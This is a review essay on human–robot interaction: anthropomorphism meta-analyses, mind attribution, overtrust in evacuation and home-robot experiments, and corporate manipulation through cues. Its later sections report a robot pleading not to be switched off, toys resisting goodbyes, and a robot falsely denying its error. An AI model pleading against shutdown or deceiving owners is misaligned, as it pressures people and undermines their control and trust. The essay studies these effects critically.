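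Even for anthropomorphism, the results of the 11 studies varied more than expected by chance. The statistic Q measures how far the studies were from their average. If only chance had separated them, Q would have been about 10, one less than the number of studies. It was 28.11, so I², the estimated share of the variation not due to chance, is (28.11 − 10) ÷ 28.11, or 64 per cent. Esterwood and colleagues checked whether the type of display explained this, but the results for screens and virtual reality were not significant either. They say screens may have a small effect that seven studies could not detect.

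There are other reasons for caution. The researchers removed three of the 12 social-presence studies as outliers, but report that keeping them would not have changed the conclusion. Participants were about 30 on average, so the results provide little evidence about children or care-home residents. Nearly half the anthropomorphism studies used versions of the Godspeed questionnaire, so ratings of how elegantly a robot moved could have hidden a change in how conscious it seemed.

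*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* (2025) looked at acceptance, including trust, enjoyment, anxiety and willingness to use a robot. Across 30 studies with 1,944 participants, physical presence had no significant overall effect (r = 0.07, confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16). That interval is narrow enough to make a large average benefit unlikely. The type of display, the robot's field of use and the person's role did not explain why results varied between studies. The paper probably draws on many of the same experiments as the work by Esterwood and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence. Acceptance also differs from attribution, since someone can happily use a robot without believing that it understands or feels anything.

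### How the findings fit together

Esterwood and colleagues' engagement result need not conflict with the 2023 meta-analysis, although they say it does. A cue can work only when the robot is physical, even if physical robots have no general advantage.

| | Pip on a screen | Pip in the room |
|---|---|---|
| No purr | 10 | 8 |
| Purr | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

In an invented example, people play with a robot four minutes longer if it purrs, but only when it is in the room with them and not when they see it on a screen. If the average playing time is ten minutes in both settings, a study that compares only the settings will find no difference. To detect that the purr's effect depends on the robot's presence, an experiment has to vary both.

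There is also little evidence on behaviour. Only five studies contributed behavioural measures to the engagement result, and their confidence interval (−0.61 to 0.26) is compatible with nearly everything Li reported.

Ratings may miss differences that behaviour reveals. Someone who sees Pip on a laptop may judge how lifelike it is by comparing it with cartoon characters, while someone with Pip in their lap may compare it with a cat. Both could choose four out of five and mean different things. *The virtual and the physical* offers a related hypothesis for researchers to test, which is that physical and virtual agents put people in different frames of mind and don't just produce stronger or weaker versions of the same response.

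The type of robot must matter too. A talking humanoid on a screen keeps its face, voice and conversation, but viewers can't stroke a robot pet on a screen or feel its weight, warmth and fur. In an experiment with Aibo, which Xu and colleagues include in their analysis, 32 people met either the physical robot or a disembodied version. The physical one produced much more social presence (r of about 0.58). One small experiment can't overturn the pooled results, but it is closer to the situation of somebody buying a robot pet than most of the pooled studies are.

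According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Do robots need bodies?*, Esterwood's group argues in a newer paper that researchers should ask when, where and for whom virtual robots can stand in for physical ones, rather than whether they can. For home robots, the most useful comparisons would involve touch and months of ownership, and include children and older people.

### How much people attribute to any robot

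Meta-analyses of cues measure the difference between two versions of a robot. They don't show how much people attribute to the plainer version, which may already be a lot. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, by Hana Kopecka and Jose Such, gives some idea of how much. They showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots and described it as an autonomous household helper. One was a Toyota machine with a single gripping arm, which scores about 10 out of 100 in a database that rates how humanlike robots look. The others were NAO, which scores 46, and Nadine, a very realistic female figure, which scores 97.

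Each participant read about ten chores that the robot had done, such as separating light and dark laundry, and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers, counting an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose.

Most explanations met that definition for all three robots. The share was 64 per cent for the Toyota machine (a gripper on wheels), 72 per cent for NAO and 74 per cent for Nadine (a near-copy of a woman). Appearance therefore had only a weak effect (a correlation of 0.18). People did not describe the more humanlike robots as intelligent more often, but they did call Nadine eerie more often than the other two.

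However, Kopecka and Such defined anthropomorphic answers broadly. "The robot wants to look after the user's health" clearly mentions a desire. But they also counted "The fridge was empty", because a robot would have to perceive the fridge to know this, and "To keep the plant healthy", because it gives a goal. People could say the same about a sensor that orders milk or a timer that waters a garden. An answer that darkness had triggered the robot's sensors counted as non-anthropomorphic, and people gave more answers like this for the Toyota machine. Some of the difference between robots may therefore be in the words people used.

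The instructions also encouraged people to mention goals and perceptions. People were told that the robot acted on its own and were asked why it did each chore, and it is hard to explain why a machine bought food without mentioning what it detected or was trying to achieve. Some of the answers were also accurate, because a household robot with a camera can register that the fridge is empty, and its software can have a goal.

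Only four answers referred to feelings, including one that described the robot as "fed up of being inside". That fits the pooled finding that humanlike design raises perceived intelligence but has no reliable effect on empathy. But people have little reason to mention feelings when they explain why a robot does a chore such as sorting laundry. If Kopecka and Such had asked why a furry robot whimpered and followed its owner to the door, they would probably have got very different answers.

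## Do people believe the robot has a mind, or only act as if it did?

When Pip's owner comes home late, she strokes the robot and says, "Sorry, were you lonely?" She may mean it, or she may be playing or speaking out of habit, as people do when they apologise to a chair they have bumped into. If she is playing, she hasn't been deceived. Even if she then rates Pip's capacity to feel at four out of five, her score doesn't prove that she is mistaken about the robot, because she may still be playing.

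Four accounts of such behaviour compete, and they disagree about what she believes.

| Account | Why she apologises | Does she think Pip was lonely? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic social response | Pip's cues set off a social habit | No, and she would say so if asked |
| Intentional stance | Treating Pip as wanting company helps her predict it | Not necessarily |
| Depiction | She is playing along with a character | Only the character was lonely |
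| Sincere belief | She thinks she has hurt it | Yes |

### Manners without belief

In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Some answered on the same computer, others on a different one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly, much as people are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks, but they denied having been polite.

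In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon review several experiments of this kind. In one, a computer taught people some facts in a male or a female voice. People thought the computer knew more about technology than about romance when its voice was male, and the reverse when it was female. Nass and Moon call such responses mindless because people apply a well-practised social rule without considering whether it fits. They argue that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. If they are right, an apology to Pip is very weak evidence of what its owner believes.

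Later evidence makes the habit look less dependable. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) ran a version of the politeness test with a robot, and their data did not support their hypotheses. Heyselaar (2023) argues that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory no longer applies to desktop computers, the machines that inspired it. What people believe also seems to matter. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people put more effort into the impression they made on an interviewer they thought was human than on one they thought was a computer.

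People also differ in how they respond, which is hard to explain if their reactions are automatic. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) compares how often people returned a robot's greeting. In the Robovie study 97 per cent did, compared with 78 per cent for a robot in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40 per cent for a talking wheelchair in a laboratory.

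Lombard and Xu defend a modified version of the theory that treats mindless responses and deliberate anthropomorphism as complementary. They want researchers to pay more attention to the quality of the cues, the setting and differences between people. Their version is more plausible than one in which everyone shares the same reflex, but it is harder to test, because a person ignoring a robot's greeting is no longer evidence against it.

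### A convenient way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of explaining what a system does, and *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) applies them to robots. Someone using the physical stance would explain Pip's whimper by tracing the currents through its circuits. Someone using the design stance would reason that the program plays a whimper when the "loneliness" number reaches 60. An owner using the intentional stance would reason that Pip wants company and will soon complain. She can't see the number, so this is probably her best way to predict the whimper, and it works whether or not Pip wants anything.

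Robot researchers often conclude that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking a view on whether those states exist. Datteri finds this unclear. He uses "attribute" more strictly than most researchers do: attributing loneliness to Pip means believing that Pip is lonely. Someone who only finds the idea useful accepts it without believing it, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument.

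On his analysis, several people could say "Pip wants company" and believe different things. One thinks Pip has a real desire, another that a rising number makes the sentence true, and a third that it is true only within a story about Pip. A fourth has no opinion. They could all tick the same box on a questionnaire, so a researcher couldn't tell from their answers which of them is mistaken about Pip.

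There is some evidence that belief changes behaviour. In the economic games that Schellen and Wykowska review, people cooperated less readily with an opponent they took to be a machine. In another experiment, people interacted with a robotic avatar, and brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active when participants believed a person controlled it than when they believed its actions were pre-programmed. But these experiments varied whether people thought there was a human behind the machine, so they can't show what happens when someone believes the machine itself has a mind.

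Prediction also doesn't explain why the owner says sorry. She could predict the whimper without feeling guilty, and few people comfort a chess program that "wants" its queen back. A defender of Dennett can fairly reply that the intentional stance concerns how people explain and predict behaviour, and that guilt needs another theory. But guilt and affection are much of what distinguishes robot pets from chess programs.

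### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer think that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet. Someone chatting to Kermit the Frog is aware of the cloth with a hand inside, the frog-shaped puppet, and the character Kermit, who can answer back. Pip likewise consists of motors and fur that form a model of an animal, and the model portrays a creature that gets lonely. Its owner can apologise to that creature and still know that Pip is a machine that needs charging.

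People can switch quickly between these views. In Denmark, an English-speaking robot called Smooth brought water to three adults and said "Cheers!" One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then spoke Danish to her companions, which would have been rude in front of a human waiter who spoke English. Neither companion returned the robot's greeting, and one had walked round it to see what it was carrying.

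This account helps explain why most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, yet 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that, because the interviewer called both the character and the machine "Robovie", many children were thinking of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling it.

Strong emotion needn't involve belief either. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which 150 students watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother talks about her daughter's death. About a fifth cried, though presumably none of them thought the actress had lost a child.

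Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) object in *People treat social robots as real social agents* that this distinction matters little once the robot is in the room. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolves are actors, but still scream. In an experiment they cite, people had to switch off a robot cat while it pleaded with them, and they knew that this would wipe its memories and personality. Some argued with it: "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" They also cite research in which people were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that criticised them if the robots were more humanlike. They see no reason for anyone to retaliate against a mere depiction.

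In their reply, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) accept that some reactions are fast and involuntary, but regard them as part of how depictions work. Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. But audiences don't call for help when Hamlet stabs Polonius. The haunted house example supports this reply better than the objection, because a visitor who believed in the werewolf would ring the police.

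For most healthy adults, playing along probably explains more of the affection than belief does. But this explanation fits almost any behaviour, since affection counts as joining in and indifference as declining to. It also explains how people respond to a robot's apparent feelings better than how they judge its abilities. If Pip works out from what its owner says that its morning song will bother a visitor, and turns it off, the song really stops, and she isn't pretending that Pip understood her.

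To play along, a person must also be able to tell the character from the machine. Clark and Fischer note that children don't separate fictional worlds as adults do until they are seven or older, but leave open what children understand about robots at each age. A resident with dementia may not be playing when they ask who will feed the robot cat.

### Saying that it has a mind

Many adults say, when asked, that a robot has a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) reanalysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched a humanoid robot called Ray. A hidden operator controlled Ray using prepared responses. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether Ray had "a mind". Overall, 53 per cent said yes, with the share ranging from 38 to 70 per cent between studies.

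Participants also rated Ray's capacities from one to seven. The more they thought it could feel, the more likely they were to say it had a mind. Each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.76, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 64 per cent. Ratings of abilities such as perceiving and moving were less strongly linked to the answer, and ratings of social and moral judgement had no clear link.

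It is less clear what people meant by yes. In the study where 70 per cent said yes, the average rating for feeling was only 2.68. Even if everyone who said no had given Ray the lowest score, those who said yes would have averaged about 3.4, still below the midpoint. Many people evidently credited Ray with a mind but doubted it could feel much. Some may have meant only that Ray processed information, and others may have been describing Ray as a character.

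The figures could also be too low, because embarrassment may hide some sincere belief, though nobody has shown how much. Koban and Banks suggest that people may be unwilling to admit that they see a mind in a machine because they feel they have broken a social norm. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* raises the same possibility about people's reluctance to say that robots can feel, and includes a plan to track participants' mouse movements for signs of hesitation.

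### Why different tests give different answers

Koban and Banks distinguish mind perception from mind ascription. Mind perception is a person's impression of what a robot can do or feel, which often forms quickly in response to cues. Mind ascription is an explicit decision that the robot has a mind. Someone who believes that only living things have minds may deny that any robot has one, however strongly it gives that impression.

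This would explain how people can link robot eyes with feeling in an implicit association test and still deny, when asked, that the robot feels anything. The test may measure their impression rather than the decision they report when asked. Koban and Banks can't say whether the impression or the decision comes first, because their participants reported both after seeing the robot. Participants may have decided that Ray had a mind and then raised their ratings to match.

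In the 155 studies that Thellman and colleagues reviewed, people generally attribute mental states least readily to computers, more readily to robots and most readily to humans. Socially interactive behaviour seems to alter this pattern. This ranking doesn't show how many people mean what they say about robots.

Schellen and Wykowska found that researchers had thoroughly validated few of their measures. One team asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken towards a remote-controlled chair, a question that requires some knowledge of philosophy and reliable insight into one's own thinking. Another team built bins that rolled towards litter and bowed. When children put the litter in, the researchers concluded that the children had attributed intentions to the bins, though a child could work out what a bowing bin is for without thinking it wants anything. A third team relied on whether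 players felt "deceived" by a robot that behaved unexpectedly in a game. Other studies asked only about pictures or written scenarios. Because the studies used such different measures, their results are hard to compare or combine.

### What would reveal belief

Better evidence would come from actions that make sense only if the person believes the robot has a mind, and that would leave the person worse off if that belief is false. Clark and Fischer imagine a forklift truck crushing a man's arm. A witness would rush to help him and call an ambulance. If the truck hit the humanoid robot Asimo instead, they expect she would take her time and report the damage to its owner. Researchers could stage safer versions of this thought experiment.

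For example, researchers could tell Pip's owner that a night in a cold cupboard will distress the robot without damaging it, and offer her money to put it there. She would have to choose in private, so that she couldn't be pretending for a child or a researcher. If she turned down a large sum, she might believe that Pip would suffer, or she might just dislike the idea, as many people would dislike sticking pins in a photograph of their mother. The researchers would need to make the same offer to owners of well-loved stuffed toys and see whether robot owners demanded more money.

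The behaviour observed so far only hints at whether people believe the robot has a mind. The care-home resident who screamed when staff took her robot dog away behaved like someone who had lost an animal, but people can also panic over losing a handbag, which they don't believe has a mind.

Belief in a robot's understanding is easier to test, because the owner can lose something if she is wrong. She might let Pip decide whether a smell of gas is worth a phone call, or rely on it to notice if her father falls. Someone who was only playing along would check for herself, though she might take the risk if she was tired or had nobody else to ask. Trusting Pip to notice a fall also doesn't require her to think that it would be upset.

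## Do these cues make people trust robots too much?

Suppose a woman buys a home robot for her elderly father and believes it detects 95 of every 100 falls, when it actually detects 70. If she acts on that belief, for instance by no longer phoning him every evening, she is overtrusting the robot, because she relies on it more than its reliability warrants. If she keeps phoning, she overestimates the robot just as much, but her father is safer.

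An owner who knows a robot's error rate can still trust it too much if she underestimates the harm an error could do. She may accept a fall detector that misses 30 falls in 100 because she imagines her father with a bruise, when he could break a hip and spend the night on the floor.

People can trust a robot more without trusting it too much. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) call trust "calibrated" when it matches what a machine can do and "distrust" when it falls short. If a friendly voice raised the owner's estimate from 55 falls in 100 to 70, it would have corrected her, but a rise from 80 to 95 would have made her error worse. Both are rises of 15 points, so a study that reports only the rise can't show whether the voice did any harm. The pooled effect of humanlike design on trust (d = 0.73) also measures only a rise, so it doesn't show whether people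 trusted robots too much.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. For Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

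While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white "arms" pointed towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried worse failures on small groups. In one test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the door and no visible way out. According to the technology site Gizmodo, two of the six people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until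 the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

The main experiment is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds. The robot's exit was real, and the familiar route was full of smoke. A volunteer could also reasonably assume that somebody had programmed an emergency robot with the best way out, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. The dark room is better evidence because people could see that the robot's advice was poor, but only six people were tested there.

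The researchers suggest that people under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. Volunteers may also have felt safe because they knew they were in a study, and someone who suspects that the smoke is fake loses nothing by following the robot. Wagner (2021) acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that this sense of safety makes it hard to stage a convincing emergency.

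The guide robot had few humanlike cues. It had pointers for arms, and a label and flashing lights instead of a robot pet's eyes and fur. So people can rely on a robot with a poor record even when little about it suggests a mind. A job title may be enough for people to trust a robot. Robinette wondered whether parents would leave a baby with a robot whose sign said "child-care robot". Product names can raise the same expectations. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver in China who crashed a Tesla while its Autopilot was on. He had not been watching the road because Tesla's promotion had led him to believe the car could drive itself.

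A later experiment with a physical robot had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. About 95 per cent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

People are less likely to follow a robot in computer simulations. In one that Wagner describes, 75 per cent followed a robot that offered to take them all the way to an exit. The figure fell to 60 per cent if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45 per cent if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12 per cent if both happened. Participants evidently gave some weight to the robot's earlier performance. Wagner says that attempts to confirm such findings with physical robots have had mixed results, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to what people would do in a real fire.

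### Giving people a reason

A robot can regain some followers by explaining itself. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used a simulated office where a robot led people in a figure of eight before reaching the meeting room. When the emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. About 60 people saw each version of the robot's message.

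| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. The figure for silence came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of the gap. Giving the empty reason "because I am a robot" had no clear effect.

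The most persuasive message was also misleading, because it offered a closer exit when both exits were equally far away. People had just watched the robot go round in circles, and they had no way to check its claim. They lost nothing by believing it, so this is evidence of persuasion but not of harm. The researchers warn that explanations could lead people to overestimate a robot's abilities, though they did not measure this. A home robot with a language model can give a fluent reason for almost anything it does, including staying silent after a fall, whether or not its sensors work.

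### A car called Iris

None of these experiments tested whether a more humanlike robot would have misled more people. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, argues that people place a different kind of trust in humanlike robots than in a factory arm. To test that idea, researchers have to change the humanlike cue and keep the rest of the robot the same.

For *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, the experimenter referred to it as "she", and recordings of a human voice gave much the same explanations. Both self-driving groups heard a person speak, but the voice seemed to belong to the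 car only in the Iris group.

After about six minutes of driving, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control. On a second course, another car pulled out and hit them in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid. The researchers measured the change in each driver's heart rate, and students rated how startled the drivers looked in videos.

Overall, people trusted Iris moderately more than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.48). Taken separately, how calm they stayed in the crash differed more (d = 0.68), while their answers to the trust questions did not differ significantly. Staying calm is an odd measure of trust, since a familiar voice might soothe a driver who doesn't particularly trust the car. Heart rate and visible startle also correlated only weakly (r = 0.28).

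Waytz and colleagues argue that Iris gained trust because she seemed to have more of a mind. Drivers rated Iris higher on the questions about mind (d = 0.65), but the questions were about how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, feel what was happening around it and anticipate what was coming. A driver could agree with all of that and mean only that the car had good sensors and software. The statistical analysis linking perceived mind to trust also included the people who drove the ordinary car, so it partly reflects the difference between a self-driving car and an ordinary one.

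The two self-driving cars had the same fixed reliability, so the experiment shows that a name and a voice can raise trust, but it can't show that anyone trusted Iris too much. People also blamed Iris less than the nameless car for the crash (d = 0.44), which suggests better judgement, since the other driver was at fault.

The researchers also recorded how long drivers looked away from the road, which is a more direct measure of reliance than heart rate. In both self-driving cars, drivers looked away less than 3 per cent of the time. With so little distraction in either group, the study could hardly have detected any carelessness the voice caused.

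### Pointing hands

A more recent experiment suggests that a robot doesn't have to seem human for people to trust it. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) showed 106 students videos of an arm reaching out from behind a curtain. Each student saw a human hand, a robot hand with five fingers or a robot gripper with three, all in the same green covering. In most of the 48 clips, the hand pointed to one of two boxes. Three seconds later, a feathered toy popped out of one of them. The hand pointed to the right box only half the time, so its pointing didn't help predict where the toy would appear.

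During the wait, students looked longer at the box that the human hand or the five-fingered robot hand had pointed to. They showed no clear preference after the gripper pointed, perhaps because it had to turn its whole hand and the gesture was harder to read. The preference did not clearly fade over the 48 clips, although the hand was wrong as often as it was right. The students relied on the pointing more than its accuracy justified, but only in a very mild sense, since looking at the wrong box had no consequences.

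Students then rated their trust from one to seven, averaging 3.92 for the five-fingered robot hand, 3.48 for the human hand and 3.40 for the gripper. Those who found the arm they saw more likeable or more intelligent trusted it more, but once the researchers accounted for these ratings, how humanlike the arm seemed did not predict trust. Trust was also unrelated to how much students used the pointing. Answers to a trust questionnaire may therefore be a poor predictor of whether an owner will act on what her robot tells her.

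These findings do not rule out an effect of humanlikeness on trust. If a humanlike hand makes a robot seem more intelligent, and people trust robots more when they seem intelligent, then an analysis that holds perceived intelligence constant will hide part of the effect. The experiment was also unlikely to show an effect of humanlikeness, because students rated the five-fingered hand and the gripper almost equally humanlike (2.13 and 2.07 out of five). Neither robot had a face or a voice. Students also rated the arm's qualities and their trust in it at the same sitting, so those who simply liked the arm may have rated it higher on everything.

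If likeability does raise trust, the finding matters for robot pets, which makers design to be likeable but seldom to look human. An owner might trust a robot pet's judgement partly because she is fond of it, though this experiment didn't test robot pets.

### Mistakes, apologies and children

People can correct their trust in a robot when they see it make a mistake, unless the robot persuades them not to. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 adults work online with a virtual warehouse robot that fetched ten boxes. In most groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times. Depending on the group, it then apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or said nothing. How well apologies and denials restored trust varied with how much of a mind people saw in the robot before the task.

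The robot brought another wrong box after promising to do better, and its claim that it had picked the correct box and something else must have gone wrong was false. Any trust it regained through these statements was not based on its performance. But participants checked every box against a serial number on a monitor, so the experiment did not test whether they would stop checking.

Experiments with preschoolers are fairly reassuring about whether children trust a robot too much when it appears to think for itself. In 2020, Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman reported on 104 three-year-olds who learned the names of unfamiliar objects from either two robots or two plain machines. In each pair, one had earlier named things correctly and the other had not. The children preferred to learn from the accurate robot, but showed no such preference between the plain machines. The preference for the accurate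 robot was stronger among children who thought the robots had agency. Seeming to have a mind made children pay more attention to a robot's record.

In a 2024 study by Xiaoqian Li and Quin Yow, 120 children in Singapore aged three to five watched either a robot or a person name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The older children distrusted an inaccurate robot about as much as an inaccurate person, while the younger ones trusted the inaccurate robot less.

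In both studies, children could easily spot the robot's mistakes because it got the names of familiar things wrong. A four-year-old has no such clue when a talking toy invents a fact about volcanoes. The children also had no history with the robots, whereas a child at home may have played with one every day for a year.

### Relying on a robot at home

The experiment closest to home life used no humanlike cues. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day, they chose between an entertaining jungle video and a dull car trip to check that the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week, it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if they had checked on none of those days.

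Average trust rose from 5.0 out of ten at the start to 7.8 after three weeks, while checks fell from 3.2 a week to 2.3. Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Good or bad customer reviews and a video of the robot succeeding or failing changed people's initial trust in the robot, but had no significant effect on how often they checked or whether the cat survived.

After 21 perfect feedings, people had reasonable grounds for thinking the robot reliable, but such a short record is weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that failed at random on 13 per cent of days would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through three weeks without a mistake (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). Checking every other day would have caught the failure in time, though it would have meant three or four dull trips a week. The mistake was to check too seldom when a failure would kill the cat. However, the cat was imaginary, and people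 might be more careful with a real one.

An owner can see every day whether a feeding robot works, but she gets much less evidence about fall detection because her father may fall only once or twice a year. Between falls, she may see the robot greet him, turn its head when he speaks and ask how he slept. None of this shows whether it can detect a fall, but it could easily persuade her that the robot is watching over him. Cues might cause overtrust in this way even if they never made anyone follow a robot into a dark room.

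The experiments don't settle whether these cues make people trust robots too much. The two with preschoolers varied both how humanlike and how reliable the robot was, but they tested whether children would accept its names for objects, not whether anyone would stop checking on it. None of the five studies of adults in the table varied both.

| Study | Humanlike cue | Robot's reliability | Evidence of trust |
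|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | Not varied | Guided people well or badly | Following it in a staged fire |
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice | Same for both self-driving cars | Ratings, calmness in a crash |
| Merwin and colleagues | Type of hand | Right half the time | Ratings, glances at a box |
| Esterwood and Robert | Not varied, but perceived mind measured | Right 7 times in 10, or always | Ratings |
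| Ullrich and colleagues | Not varied | Perfect until the fourth week | Ratings, number of checks |

The staged-fire and feeding-robot studies show that people sometimes rely on a machine more than they should. The car and pointing-hands studies show that a machine's design can change how much people trust it. It is reasonable to guess that a warm voice or an attentive face would make some owners check less often than they should, but these studies don't show that.

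Researchers could test this directly by giving families a robot that watches for falls, with either a warm voice or a plain beep. Half of each group would get a version that detects 95 of 100 staged falls, and the other half one that detects 70. After the families had watched a few trials, the researchers would count how often they checked for falls themselves. If the voice reduced checking only for the better detector, it would be helping people rely on a robot when that was justified, but if it reduced checking just as much for the worse one, it would be causing overtrust.

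## Can a company use these cues to manipulate owners?

If a robot's warm voice leads a woman to check on her father less often, that effect may be unplanned. But the company that chose the voice wants her to spend money, share information about her home and renew her subscription, and it could design the robot's cues to get her to do so.

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a false impression or a weakness. Persuasion is broader. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) defines it as the process of creating or changing emotions, thoughts or behaviour, which includes honest advice as well as trickery. Suppose Pip tells its owner that its battery holds half its original charge and that a new one costs $40. If both figures are right, she has a reason to buy one, and she can check it. If Pip whimpers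 until she pays for a digital "treat", and she pays because she thinks it is hungry, the company has manipulated her. It may have manipulated her even if she knows that Pip can't be hungry, because people find a whimper hard to ignore and paying stops the noise. But if she buys Pip a scarf because she enjoys dressing it up, she hasn't been manipulated, any more than someone who buys clothes for a doll has.

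A company could turn cues against an owner in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route to harm | How it could work with Pip | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for purchases or more time | Pip whimpers for a treat, or begs its owner not to switch it off | Laboratory: a plea makes some people leave a robot on. Inferred: it would also make owners spend more |
| Drawing out private information | Pip asks about her family and job while they play | Laboratory: most people answer a robot's personal questions |
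| Hiding what the robot senses | Pip shuts its displayed eyes while its camera records | Inferred from how people read eyes |
| Making attachment costly when a service ends | The company turns off the servers that Pip needs, or charges more to keep them on | Documented: children's distress at shutdowns. Inferred: companies using attachment to raise prices |

### Asking for money or time

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, written when home robots were mostly vacuum cleaners and Aibos, Scheutz warns that owners become attached to robots that don't become attached to them. He imagines a hacker who takes over a robot and uses the owner's attachment to talk her into buying things. A friend who did this might feel guilty and stop, but the robot would feel no guilt.

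Scheutz therefore suggests building robots that have feelings of their own. That looks like weak protection, because salespeople have feelings and still sell customers things they don't need, and a company that profited from the sales would choose which feelings to install. *Examining attachment to robots*, which Scheutz later co-wrote with Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022), is milder and looks for ways to keep the benefits of attachment while reducing the risks of deception and subconscious influence.

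A robot wouldn't have to be hacked to manipulate its owner, since the manufacturer already controls it. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) raises the possibility of a robot that claims to love its owner while selling her small digital extras or asking her to buy it brothers and sisters. These are warnings about what a robot could do, and the experimental evidence concerns time rather than money.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether a robot's plea would discourage people from switching it off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. NAO joked and talked about its birthday with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others.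 A hidden experimenter chose what it said. Then a voice from a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. NAO responded to 43 of them with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

Of those 43 people, 13 left the robot on, compared with only one of the 42 who heard no plea. Among those who reached for the switch, people who had heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, and the others waited 4.7. NAO's friendliness made no significant difference to whether people left it on. The plea delayed people longer after the businesslike conversation (14.4 seconds) than after the friendly one (6.2 seconds), perhaps because the outburst clashed with what they had seen of the robot so far. A plea may therefore work even if people haven't befriended the robot, although ten minutes is too short to form much of a friendship.

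Some participants left NAO on because they felt sorry for it or because it had said it didn't want to be switched off. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of pressing the wrong thing, so fewer than 13 people may have left it on for its own sake. The other 30 of the 43 participants tried to switch it off, although they would have lost nothing by leaving it on. A person's instruction seems to influence people more than sympathy for a robot does. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant followed an experimenter's orders to give a robot the strongest electric shock available, although many were uncomfortable doing so.

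Some toys already make a milder version of NAO's plea. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested talking AI toys, and some of them acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. The tests don't show that this led children to stay longer, or that anyone at the companies had asked for it. The toys may have picked up the behaviour because language models learn from human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes.

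Whether a company profits from such a goodbye depends on how it charges. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that every answer from an online language model costs the robot's maker money, which makers often recover through a subscription. If the owner pays a fixed monthly fee, an extra hour of chat loses the company money. The company profits if she is too attached to cancel, so it has more reason to make the robot plead when she tries to cancel than when she says goodnight.

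### Drawing out private information

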